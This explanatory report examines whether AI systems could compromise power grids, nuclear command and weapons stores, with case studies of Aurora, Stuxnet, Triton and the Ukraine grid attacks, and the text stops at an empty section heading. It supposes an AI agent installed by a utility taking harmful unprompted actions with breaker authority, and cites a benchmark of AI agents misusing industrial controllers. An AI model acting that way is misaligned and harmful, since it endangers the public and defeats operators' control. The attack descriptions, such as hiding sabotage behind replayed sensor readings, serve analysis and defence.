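# Could an AI system compromise power grids, nuclear command and military stockpiles through cyber operations?

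## How grids, nuclear command and weapons stores are run, and what access an AI might have

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, communications and transport. The US government divides it into sixteen sectors, all of which use computers to run physical equipment. Much of the worry about AI starts with these computers, because an AI system that is very good with software might be able to control the equipment they run.

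An AI system could hold a great deal of data about a power grid, a nuclear command system or a weapons depot and still be unable to shut off power, launch a weapon or remove anything from the depot. Whether it could use the data to gain control depends on how people run each of these, and they run them quite differently.

### How a grid stays in balance

A grid consists of generators, high-voltage transmission lines that carry power over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines that take it to customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the reliability of the US high-voltage grid. Its staff's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes each interconnected grid as essentially one large machine. North America has four such grids, with only a few small links between them.

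Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so generators have to produce most of it at the instant customers use it. North American grids run at a frequency of 60 cycles per second. The frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. FERC's staff compare the frequency to the water level in a tank, with generation flowing in and demand flowing out.

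Most corrections to the grid's frequency are automatic. Heavy spinning turbines resist changes of speed, which gives other controls a moment to respond. Devices called governors sense how fast each generator's shaft is turning and adjust the power going into the turbine within a fraction of a second. Central automatic controls then bring the frequency back to its target. About a hundred organizations called balancing authorities schedule generation to match expected demand, and grid operators also hold spare capacity for surprises, as the Department of Energy explains. If a large generator fails in Kentucky, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the eastern grid each add a little power to cover the loss. If the frequency still drops dangerously low, automatic equipment protects the rest of the grid by blacking out blocks of customers, which engineers call load shedding.

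Under a rule known as N-1, operators must also ensure that the grid can survive the unexpected loss of its most important generator or line at any time. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another. Most areas can survive two or more losses at once.

This means that an attacker who knocks out one piece of equipment, even a big one, should not be able to bring down a region. The protection is limited, because planners mostly have storms, fallen trees and worn-out parts in mind, while an attacker can pick several targets and hit them together. Failures can also cascade, as on August 14, 2003, when a blackout that began in Ohio spread through eastern Canada and back into New York and New England.

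### What happens to a command

Operators monitor and run the grid from control rooms. Their software gathers measurements from distant sites every few seconds or minutes, displays them, raises alarms and sends commands back. Many of those commands go to substations, the fenced yards where transformers change the voltage and circuit breakers connect or disconnect lines. Most substations have no staff on site.

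Programmable logic controllers and protective relays handle much of the local control. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves, breakers or motors. A protective relay disconnects grid equipment when it detects a dangerous electrical condition, such as the surge of current when a tree touches a line. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US government's standard reference on the subject, notes that relays usually carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the control room. If a fault persists after the nearest relay should have cleared it, a backup relay trips and disconnects a somewhat larger piece of the grid.

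A wrong command can therefore fail in several ways. One is that the PLC ignores or overwrites it. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI agents can misuse these controllers, describes how a PLC runs in a loop, reading its sensors, calculating its outputs, sending them to the equipment and starting again. If an intruder changes a value that the program recalculates on every pass, the next pass overwrites the change. If the value plays no part in controlling the process, the PLC may accept the change, but nothing physical happens.

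A command can also take effect and then trigger a protective device, such as a relay. Plants that handle dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. If neither the controller nor these protections stop the command, people can reverse it. Stouffer and colleagues advise owners to design their systems so that staff can fall back from full automation to partly manual and then fully manual operation.

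None of these protections is absolute. Relays and safety systems are also computers, and some modern safety systems are connected to the control system they are supposed to back up. Stouffer and colleagues list interference with protective equipment among the incidents an owner should prepare for, along with false readings that hide changes from operators or trick them into taking the wrong action. They also describe a scenario in which nobody sends a bad command. The radio network that carries control signals fails, and operators can no longer see the state of the grid. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout.

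### Office computers, machine computers and the gap between them

Information technology (IT) means office and business computing. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, including control-room software, PLCs and relays. The two have grown more alike as OT has adopted standard hardware and operating systems, but their owners still have different priorities for each.

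A company can tolerate an hour without email, and usually worries more that someone will read or alter its data. An OT owner worries first about people getting hurt, then about keeping the process running correctly, and only after that about secrecy. OT owners therefore often leave known software flaws unfixed for a long time, because a patch can break things. The manufacturer and the owner both have to test it, and installing it may mean stopping the process, which the owner must schedule days or weeks ahead. Rebooting to fix a problem is often not an option. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five for office computers, so some of it runs on operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Some of it lacks encryption or even password protection, and has no spare computing power to add them.

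So an intruder who reaches OT may find old flaws still unfixed. But the equipment is also unfamiliar, sometimes with proprietary software, and operating it properly takes a control engineer's knowledge. Few people have that knowledge, which has helped protect these systems, and AI might plausibly weaken that protection.

The other protection is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. Under the standard definition, data can cross the gap only when a person moves it by hand. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes this definition from a mailing-list debate about the term, in which one proposal was to add that wireless links also count as connections. People use the term loosely, and only one of the three kinds of air gap that TechTarget lists is complete physical isolation. The other two are a system cut off from its neighbors on the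 same rack and a "logical" gap, in which the separation is done by software. Even complete physical isolation doesn't block data that a technician carries in on a memory stick.

Segmentation is more common. The owner divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them, typically by putting a buffer zone between the office network and the one that runs the machinery, and requiring separate logins on each side.

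Grid control systems used to stand alone, but FERC's staff note that many now have some electronic path to the outside world. In *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, Leslie Abrahams and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) say the US grid's main weaknesses include its age, the growing share of its operational technology (OT) that is connected, and its division among thousands of utilities with very different budgets. They cite an industry estimate that the grid gains about 60 new vulnerable points a day. That estimate measures exposure, and many of those points may not give an attacker a route to a breaker.

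### Nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, support the decision about how to respond, and carry orders to nuclear forces. The American version has some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It has to keep working during and after a nuclear attack.

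"Compromising" NC3 could mean causing a launch that no president ordered, creating a false warning that pushes a president toward ordering one, or stopping a real order from arriving. The system guards against false warnings by using two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites. To prevent unauthorized launches, missile crews need a code that comes from outside, as the Department of Defense explains in its chapter on *Nuclear Surety*, its term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. A PLC on the grid carries out any command it accepts as valid, but in NC3 people must act on a message before a weapon is launched.

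### Weapons stores

Three overlapping safeguards protect a weapons store: an inventory of what it should contain, physical custody by people accountable for the contents, and limits on who may enter.

The Department of Defense's *Physical Security of Sensitive Conventional Arms, Ammunition, and Explosives (AA&E)* (2012, last amended in 2020) requires units to count their firearms and most sensitive missiles by serial number each month. The person counting should not be the armorer, anyone who can enter the store alone, or the person who did the previous month's count. Anyone who enters unescorted needs written permission. The people who keep the keys are not allowed unescorted access, so opening the store quietly would take at least two people acting together. Alarms ring at a station that can send an armed response, which should arrive within 15 minutes. If the numbers do not match, staff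 must not record the difference as a paperwork error until an investigation has ruled out theft.

Editing the inventory database therefore does not move any weapons, and the next count should expose the change. Counts are not fully reliable, though, because counters accept the number on a sealed crate's label unless they see signs of tampering. A false record might also help an employee steal weapons or lead an honest clerk to ship them to the wrong place, which is presumably why the department wants special checks on requests for its most dangerous missiles.

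Electronic entry systems, a form of OT, are another possible target. A reader scans a badge, a controller checks it against a server, and the lock releases. A person who controlled the server could admit anyone. But the department's rules for arms stores rely heavily on high-security padlocks and internal locks, which a server cannot open.

The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Whoever has custody of a weapon is responsible for its movement and for all access to it. At least two certified people must be present whenever anyone has access, and each must be able to recognize when the other does something wrong. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Manual 21-203* (2024) also requires inventory reports twice a year, audits, and a document for transfers of custody.

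### Three levels of access

An AI system, or its user, may have any of three very different kinds of access to infrastructure, which people often conflate. It may have only data, a foothold (a first working access inside the target's network), or the authority to issue commands that equipment or people will carry out.

| Level of access | Power grid | Nuclear command | Weapons store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
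| Data only | A diagram of a substation | A description of the warning radars | A copy of the inventory |
| Foothold on a network | A working login on a utility's office network | Access to a supplier's computers | An account on a base's logistics network |
| Authority to issue commands | Use of a control-room workstation that can open breakers | Ability to send an order that crews accept as genuine | Power to approve a release that custodians honor |

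The categories can overlap. A stolen file of passwords is data, but it may also provide most of what an attacker needs to gain a foothold. A foothold on an office network is much less useful than one on the control network, because segmentation is meant to keep intruders from moving between the two.

Intruders sometimes gain and keep access to a system so they can disrupt it later, which is called pre-positioning. Abrahams and Williams of CSIS write that there is strong evidence of China doing this in US energy systems, without causing outages so far. This is serious, but keeping access for years does not prove that an intruder could cause an outage on command.

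The three targets differ most in the bottom row of the table. On the grid, control of a computer session can be enough to give someone the authority to issue commands. In nuclear command and in a weapons store, much of that authority depends on codes, keys and the judgment of people who are supposed to refuse irregular orders. An AI would have to deceive or recruit those people.

### Four steps from data to harm

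To turn data into harm, an attacker must learn the system, get in, change what it does, and then keep the harm going despite safeguards and operators. Alder Road, an invented substation that supplies a town of 30,000 people, serves as an example.

An attacker needs to learn what equipment Alder Road contains and which parts of town depend on it. Some of this is in planning documents and manufacturers' manuals, and AI is good at reading many documents quickly. But documents go out of date, and an engineer may have changed a setting without updating the drawing.

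An attacker who has a drawing still needs a way to connect to Alder Road. That takes a login, a flaw in an exposed system, or help from an insider. If the attacker gets into the utility's office network, they still have to get from there to the control network.

If an attacker gets across and sends a command, it could open a breaker and cut power to half the town. It could also have no effect, because it changed a value that does not matter or because the controller overwrote it.

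If an attacker opens a breaker and cuts power to a town, an alarm alerts the control room operator, who closes it. If the remote link is dead, a crew drives out and works the equipment by hand, and the town has power again that evening. To cause lasting harm, the attacker has to stop people from restoring power, strike many places at once, or damage something that takes a long time to replace. Large transformers are the usual worry because manufacturers build them to individual designs, which takes a long time. Many utilities keep spares for that reason.

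Zhou and colleagues designed their test around this problem. They record separately whether an AI agent found the controller, got valid data from it, changed any value, changed one that matters to the process, disturbed the process, and kept it in the harmful state. The agent starts with a network path to the controller, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could gain that access itself. Most evidence about AI and infrastructure likewise covers only some of the steps in an attack, and success at one step is weak evidence of success at the others.

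The steps also apply to the other two targets, with some changes. In a weapons store, the last step requires somebody to carry off the weapons and escape. In nuclear command, the last step may hardly exist, because a false warning has to be believed only until a leader acts on it, and nobody can recall a launched missile. Nearly all the protection therefore has to work earlier.

### Misuse and unprompted action

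An AI could be involved in an attack in two ways. In misuse, a person decides to attack and uses AI as a tool, perhaps to interpret documents or to carry out most of the work. In unprompted action, an AI agent does something harmful while pursuing another task or aim, without anyone telling it to attack. An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools and adjusts to the results.

Evidence about misuse applies only partly to an AI acting on its own. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents a harmful goal in the instructions. Such tests can show what an agent is able to do when a person gives it a target, but not whether it would choose such a target itself. Results also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions. An agent acting unprompted has only the harness that somebody gave it for another job.

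The two cases also start from different levels of access. A person misusing AI usually has to get in from outside, while an agent that a utility has installed already has access and may have authority to issue commands. At Alder Road, a badly behaved agent with control of the breakers would start at the third step. Infrastructure operators are looking to AI for efficiency and better decisions, which led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, to publish *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The dangers it lists include models that gradually stop matching the process they describe and safety procedures that get bypassed. Neither requires an attacker or an AI with hostile aims.

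US policy is against giving an AI that kind of authority over nuclear weapons. In a 2024 defense law, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. That statement creates no technical barrier, and it leaves room for AI at earlier stages. General Anthony Cotton, while head of the command responsible for US nuclear forces, said the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and keep a human "in the loop", according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI in that position could not order a launch, but it could misinterpret sensor data for people who have only minutes to decide.

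## Attacks that damaged or endangered industrial equipment: Stuxnet, Triton and the Aurora test

Governments learned to break machines with software well before AI could help them do it. The best-documented cases are the US Aurora test on a generator, the Stuxnet attacks on an Iranian uranium plant, and the Triton intrusion at a Saudi refinery, which a mistake exposed. In both the Stuxnet and Triton attacks, the intruders needed more than code, and some of what they needed was not information.

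### A generator in Idaho

In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by reprogramming a protective relay. The generator could supply well over a thousand homes.

A generator must turn in step with the grid before the two are connected. If a breaker connects them out of step, the much larger grid abruptly forces the generator into step, and the jolt travels down the shaft into the engine. The Idaho team made the relay disconnect the generator and reconnect it out of step several times. The machine shuddered, threw off parts and began to smoke. This took about three minutes, including pauses to inspect the damage.

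The Aurora test showed that a command could do damage that takes months to repair, and that a device meant to protect a machine could destroy it. Before then, an engineer could reasonably assume that a hacked breaker would only cause an outage, which someone could end by closing the breaker again.

But the Idaho team owned the generator, knew how it was wired and had full authority over the relay, so the test provided no evidence about how an outsider would get in. A utility may also have equipment that blocks this kind of reconnection, and N-1 planning is meant to keep the grid running after the loss of one generator, even a much bigger one.

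### The plant at Natanz

Stuxnet is malware, meaning software written to do harm. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the United States and Israel were its main developers and wanted to slow Iran's nuclear program without going to war. Neither government has officially acknowledged a role.

Stuxnet targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old design that broke often. The German control-system specialist Ralph Langner explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they broke and by adding an unusual protection system. When a centrifuge started to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others in its group, called a cascade, so the rest could keep running. If the gas pressure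 then rose too far, another valve let some gas out.

Stuxnet's first attack used this protection system against the centrifuges. The malware took over the PLCs that controlled the system and waited, sometimes for weeks, until the plant was running steadily. Then it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into a cascade but could not get out. The rising pressure put extra stress on the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the centrifuges.

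Operators watching their screens would have seen nothing wrong. Before interfering with the valves, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then played in a loop throughout the attack. The plant's own control program received the same false readings, so automatic alarms did not go off either. The malware targeted only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

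The second attack, which began in 2009, was much simpler and changed the speed of the rotors. They normally turned at about 63,000 revolutions per minute, and the malware set their target speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate badly. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the top speed was close to the maximum an IR-1 rotor can withstand, but noted that 15 minutes may have been too short for the rotors to reach it.

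Langner found that only the first attack used recorded readings, though many accounts of Stuxnet, including Aanonsen's, attribute them to the second, the speed attack. During the speed attack, the malware suspended the plant's normal program. That program updated the speed readings, so any display would have kept showing the last normal value. Langner thinks an experienced worker in the hall could have heard the attack by taking off their ear protection.

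### Across the air gap and out into the world

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the malware in. The first version infected a computer only when someone opened an infected project file for the Siemens software that engineers use to program PLCs. The later version could also copy itself across local networks and onto memory sticks.

Each copy of the later version recorded the computers it had passed through. The security company Symantec collected more than 3,000 samples, and its *Stuxnet Dossier* uses these records to trace about 12,000 infections to ten original ones, in five organizations that all had a presence in Iran. Langner concludes that the attackers were infecting contractors, whose computers were easier to reach than the plant. The contractors would eventually carry their laptops past the guards and plug them into the equipment as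 part of their job.

This is an inference, though a good one. Symantec's analysts also thought a contractor or insider probably carried the malware in, but they labeled their scenario speculation. Albright and colleagues suggested that it entered on the personal computers of the plant's own staff. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, who brought the malware into Natanz in 2007 with equipment he installed there. That account depends largely on interviews with intelligence officers. If it is right, the attackers used an agent to deliver the first version and relied on unwitting carriers afterward, which would fit the change in how the malware spread.

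Contractors could carry Stuxnet to their other clients, whose own contractors could spread it further. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. Langner rejects the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape from Natanz, because an infected PLC contained only the code that attacked centrifuges, which could not spread.

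Stuxnet's spread exposed the operation. Someone had submitted a copy of the first version to a public malware-scanning site in November 2007, but nobody recognized it for years. The later version used several previously unknown Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, which made it look far more suspicious to a specialist. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010. In August, Iran blocked the connections through which the attackers updated the malware, so they could no longer change it or call it off.

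### Counting broken centrifuges

No one outside Iran knows how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. The usual figure of about 1,000 is an estimate by Albright and colleagues, based on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz.

The number of centrifuges installed at Natanz peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, which together held about 1,800 centrifuges, and it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at around that time. Officials close to the IAEA estimated that up to 10 percent of IR-1 centrifuges broke in a normal year. At a plant of that size, that would be up to about 220 in three months, so something other than normal breakage probably contributed to the losses.

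It is less certain that Stuxnet was the cause. A batch of badly made parts could have had the same effect, although the section had run well for months. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-speed equipment that the malware searches for. But the malware contains a normal running frequency of 1,064 cycles per second, which a government official had also given them for the IR-1 in 2008. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, also admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Stuxnet is the best explanation, but the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of how many centrifuges Iran replaced, and some of those would have failed anyway.

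The effect on Iran's program is even harder to estimate. Production of low-enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, though the plant needed more gas for each unit it produced during that time. In a follow-up quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Albright's team concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the program back two years. Both could be right if the sabotage mainly kept Iran from adding capacity later.

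Langner also argues that the attackers did not want to destroy more. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve, so wrecking every running machine at once might have gained no more time and would have exposed the operation. The code offers some support for this. The first attack monitored the pressure closely enough to stop short of mass destruction, and the second did not disable the plant's protection system, though it easily could have. Still, the number of broken rotors does not settle whether the attackers held back, because an attack that underperformed would have broken about as many as one meant to be subtle.

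### What Stuxnet needed besides code

The attackers knew how the plant's valves and pressure sensors were arranged, how many centrifuges were in each stage of a cascade, and which PLCs controlled them. Albright and colleagues point out that some of this went beyond what the IAEA knew, because Iran had never let inspectors look closely at the control equipment. Langner doubts that anyone could have learned it just by studying the plant's computers. He thinks people who had spent years sabotaging Iran's nuclear supplies by older methods must have helped.

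Attackers can run a separate operation just to gather such information. Duqu, spyware related to Stuxnet, contained no code for industrial equipment. Its operators were looking for design documents that could help them mount a later attack, according to Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011).

Besides knowing the plant, the attackers had to test whether their code would work as expected. Symantec's analysts thought the attackers would have needed a copy of the control equipment, and estimated that five to ten core developers, plus managers and testers, could have written and tested the software in about six months. Langner argues that the attackers must also have had a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, since an empty centrifuge reacts differently to changes in pressure or speed. He infers this from how complicated the attack was, and it is hard to see how anyone could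 have been confident in it without such a test. Very few organizations could build a working cascade.

The operation also took years. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, shows that the domain names of the first version's control servers date from November 2005, so at least four and a half years passed between the start of the project and its discovery. The only public spending figure comes from press reports that the Bush administration authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. This is a poor measure of what Stuxnet cost, because it includes other projects and leaves out everything the intelligence agencies involved had already built and learned.

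Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who did not mind being noticed could have saved that money, but the false readings also kept the operators from stepping in, which allowed the harm to go on for months.

A discovery announced in April 2026 suggests that this kind of sabotage is older than Stuxnet and does not always require control of a machine. Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne described fast16, malware that they date to 2005. *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it spread through networks and altered the results of programs used for high-precision calculations. An engineer who trusts a slightly wrong simulation may build something that fails, even if no intruder tampers with a PLC. The attacker would have to know which calculations matter and would have little control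 over when anything broke.

The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Fast16 Malware* (2026) that Fast16 was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was deployed against Iran. Paganini is more cautious about its origin. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, treats the disclosure itself as a display of American power. The code's capabilities are much clearer than its actual effects, and nobody has published data on those effects comparable to the IAEA's centrifuge counts for Stuxnet.

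### Does Stuxnet show that such attacks are hard?

In a 2013 article, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that turning software into a weapon was so complicated that it slightly favored countries that were already powerful, and made defense more feasible than people assumed. He argued that Stuxnet had been widely misread as proof that software lets the weak strike the strong.

Lindsay continued this argument a year later in *A Cyber Disagreement*, a published debate with Lucas Kello of Oxford University. He asked why there had been so few major attacks if attackers really have the advantage. He knew of only one that had damaged physical infrastructure, and it had taken years of reconnaissance against a victim that used default passwords and had not fixed publicly known flaws. The attack also worked only while it stayed secret, and the need for secrecy limited how much damage it could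 do.

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University reached a similar conclusion by comparing costs and benefits in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She argues that attackers lose much of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center, she found that Stuxnet was relatively ineffective and probably cost the attackers more than the defenders. Her analysis also considers how much each side valued the outcome, which matters a great deal here because a year's delay to an Iranian bomb might have been worth far more to Israel than the price of the centrifuges.

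Kello replied that a lack of severe attacks does not prove that cyber weapons are weak. Countries may be holding back because they fear retaliation, and nobody infers from the lack of nuclear attacks that nuclear weapons don't work. He also worried that groups outside government control might be less cautious. His argument is a fair answer to Lindsay's question, but it can't settle how difficult severe attacks are, because it would fit almost any number of them, including none.

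Aanonsen recounts how more recent scholars have continued the argument. Lennart Maschmeyer holds that attackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another, so their operations tend to be too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be of much use. Jason Healey accepts that these trade-offs exist, but notes that an attacker can hit many systems at once and that states have mostly not yet been willing to take greater risks.

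Langner's own, more practical objection is that a copycat would have no reason to attack a secret, one-of-a-kind plant. Power stations, substations and chemical plants use standard products from a handful of manufacturers, so someone who understands one facility understands much of many others. Once a specialist has worked out an attack, others can package it into tools that require far less skill. Langner grants that attacking a single substation would be nearly pointless, but thinks simpler attacks on many at once could bring down a grid.

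Lindsay and Slayton's accounts of what Stuxnet cost are persuasive, and so is Langner's argument that others could do damage for less. But operators can intervene early if a cheaper attack isn't hidden, so it has to do its damage fast, as Aurora did, or hit many places at once. Langner asserts, but doesn't demonstrate, that an attack on many sites could cause a cascading failure. The attacks on Ukraine's grid that began in 2015 are better evidence on that point.

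### The refinery that shut itself down

In 2017 intruders tried to tamper with the safety system of the Petro Rabigh refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The system was a standard product of the kind Langner had in mind, made by the French company Schneider Electric and used in plants around the world.

The refinery shut down unexpectedly in June, and engineers attributed it to an equipment fault. After a second shutdown in August, investigators found that intruders had reached the computer used to program the safety controllers and had been loading their own code onto the controllers. Researchers named the malware Triton. Each controller had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the keys in the position that allowed it.

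An unexpected shutdown revealed the intrusion. The safety controllers run their program on several processors at once and check that these agree. In December 2017 the security company FireEye, which had responded to the incident, reported that this check had failed while the intruders were at work, and that the controllers had then shut the process down, as they are designed to do when they detect a fault in themselves. FireEye judged that the intruders had probably caused the shutdown by accident while still developing a way to do physical damage.

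Nobody was hurt, and how far the intruders meant to go remains unknown. To cause an explosion, they would have had to disable the safety system and also either push the refinery into a dangerous state or wait for an ordinary malfunction to do so. But a working version of Triton could have left the staff relying on a safety system that no longer worked, in a plant full of flammable and poisonous material.

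In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a research institute belonging to Russia's defense ministry. They allege that after the refinery attack, he and others tried and failed to break into an American company that owned similar refineries.

Triton partly fits Langner's forecast, because the attackers chose a common product and could have reused their work elsewhere. But he also expected that such attacks would not need a state's resources, and the prosecutors say a state institute was behind this one. Even so, the attackers were still trying to get their code to work on a live refinery, where a failed experiment shut down the plant and led to an investigation.

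### Which requirements were information

Some of what these attackers needed could fit in a file that someone might steal, buy or find. The rest could not.

| What the attack needed | Could a file supply it? |
| --- | --- |
| Plant layout, equipment models and normal readings | Yes, as long as the file is up to date |
| Software flaws and stolen certificates | Yes |
| An understanding of how the equipment breaks | Mostly, although experienced engineers know things that nobody has written down |
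| Confidence that the code will work | Only in part, because someone has to try it on real equipment or a very good copy |
| A way into the control system | Only in part, because passwords help on a connected network but somebody has to cross an air gap |
| Time inside the network without being noticed | No |

The information was hard to get. Much of what Stuxnet's makers knew about Natanz was secret, and Triton's makers had to work out how the safety controllers communicated because the manufacturer had not published the protocol. An AI system that already had such data would have a head start. AI may also make it quicker to turn such data into working code, a possibility that later experiments have tested.

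Stuxnet also had physical requirements. Design documents could not show its developers how a particular rotor would behave when full of gas, and someone had to bring the malware into Natanz. The engineers in the Aurora test did not need a spy or stolen plans, but only because they had been given the generator and full control of the relay.

The attackers' knowledge of Natanz also went out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner notes that this alone would have made Stuxnet's first attack useless.

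## Cyberattacks on electricity supply, 2015 to 2026

Langner warned that simple attacks on many substations could bring down a grid, and an attack in Ukraine partly tested this two years later. On December 23, 2015, intruders switched off substations at three power companies there within about half an hour, causing the first publicly confirmed blackout by cyberattack. Attackers have since cut power in Ukraine at least twice more, wrecked control equipment at energy sites across Poland and, according to press reports, stopped a small British generator for four days.

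### Ukraine, 2015

CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US Energy Department program, traces the attackers' preparations for the blackout to May 2014, nineteen months earlier, when fraudulent emails probably first gave them access. Once inside the companies' office networks, they collected passwords, including some that employees used to reach the control network remotely.

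On the day, the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. (*10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, by the industrial security company Dragos, gives 30 substations, the same number that one of the three companies reported for its own network.) Some operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. The breakers worked as designed, opening on commands from the companies' own control software.

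To hinder the response, the intruders also disabled devices that pass commands to the substations, erased computers and tied up a call center with fake calls so that customers could not report outages. This slowed the companies, but staff abandoned remote control, drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing center and a security training institute, describes an outage of about three hours at one company. All three companies had restored power within about six hours.

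All three companies were still operating under constraints two months later, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems. The team could not examine the technical evidence itself and relied on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organizations, whose accounts agreed. It also learned that intruders had entered three other organizations without disrupting their operations.

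The attribution to Russia is about as firm as it can be without a trial. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of hacks that included this attack and another on Ukraine's grid a year later. Security researchers call the group Sandworm. The British and Ukrainian governments also blame Russia.

The blackout did not spread beyond the customers served by the substations that the intruders switched off. This counts only somewhat against Langner's prediction, because these were distribution substations, at the outer edge of the grid. Disconnecting them removes demand without overloading the large lines that carry power between regions.

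### The 2016 attack on Kyiv

The next attack hit a transmission substation, which matters more to the wider grid. Shortly before midnight on December 17, 2016, it cut power to part of Kyiv that accounted for about a fifth of the city's consumption at that hour. The outage lasted a little over an hour, until staff switched to manual control and closed the breakers. Researchers who investigated said the intruders had been in the transmission company's network for about six months.

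This time the malware, which researchers named Industroyer or CrashOverride, could itself send commands to breakers using the same protocols as control centers, so nobody had to operate the controls by hand. It was the first known malware built to attack a power grid, and someone with the right knowledge could have adapted it for other grids.

Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also wanted to damage equipment. The malware included a component meant to disable protective relays after the breakers had opened. Staff would then have hurried to reconnect the lines, as they had the year before, without knowing that the equipment was unprotected. A fault at that moment could have damaged it badly. The component failed because of mistakes in its code.

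Slowik inferred this plan from the code and the order of events, and nobody has confirmed it. But the attackers had code for disabling relays, which is hard to explain if they wanted only a short outage. They had seen crews restore power within hours in 2015, and they seem to have looked for a way to make the repair cause damage. Like Triton's makers the following year, they failed because their code did not work properly on real equipment.

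### Ukraine in 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm tried again to cut power in Ukraine. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the Slovak security company ESET announced that they had stopped an attack that used a new version of Industroyer against high-voltage substations. The attackers had entered the energy company's network by February and set the malware to run on the evening of April 8. Ukrainian officials said a successful attack would have cut power to about two million people.

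That figure is for an attack that did not happen, and it may assume that every part of it would have worked. The defenders may also not have succeeded completely. *MIT Technology Review* obtained an earlier Ukrainian government document according to which the attackers had briefly switched off nine substations. Officials replied that the document was preliminary and wrong.

Sandworm caused an outage on October 10, 2022, according to Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that responded to the incident. The intruders had been in the victim's network since at least June and may have had access to its control system for up to three months. They opened breakers using the control software's own functions rather than specialized grid malware. Mandiant estimated that they could have developed this part of the attack in as little as two months. Two days after the outage, they erased files on the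 office network, which destroyed some of the evidence.

Mandiant's account is good evidence that Sandworm had found a quicker way to open breakers, but it contains almost no evidence about the harm, because Mandiant did not publish the location, the number of customers affected or how long they were without power.

Russia also began mass missile strikes on Ukrainian cities and power plants on October 10. President Volodymyr Zelensky said eight days later that strikes had destroyed 30 percent of the country's power stations. Mandiant could not tell whether Russia had timed the cyberattack to coincide with the missiles. The missiles caused nearly all the lasting damage.

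### Poland, December 2025

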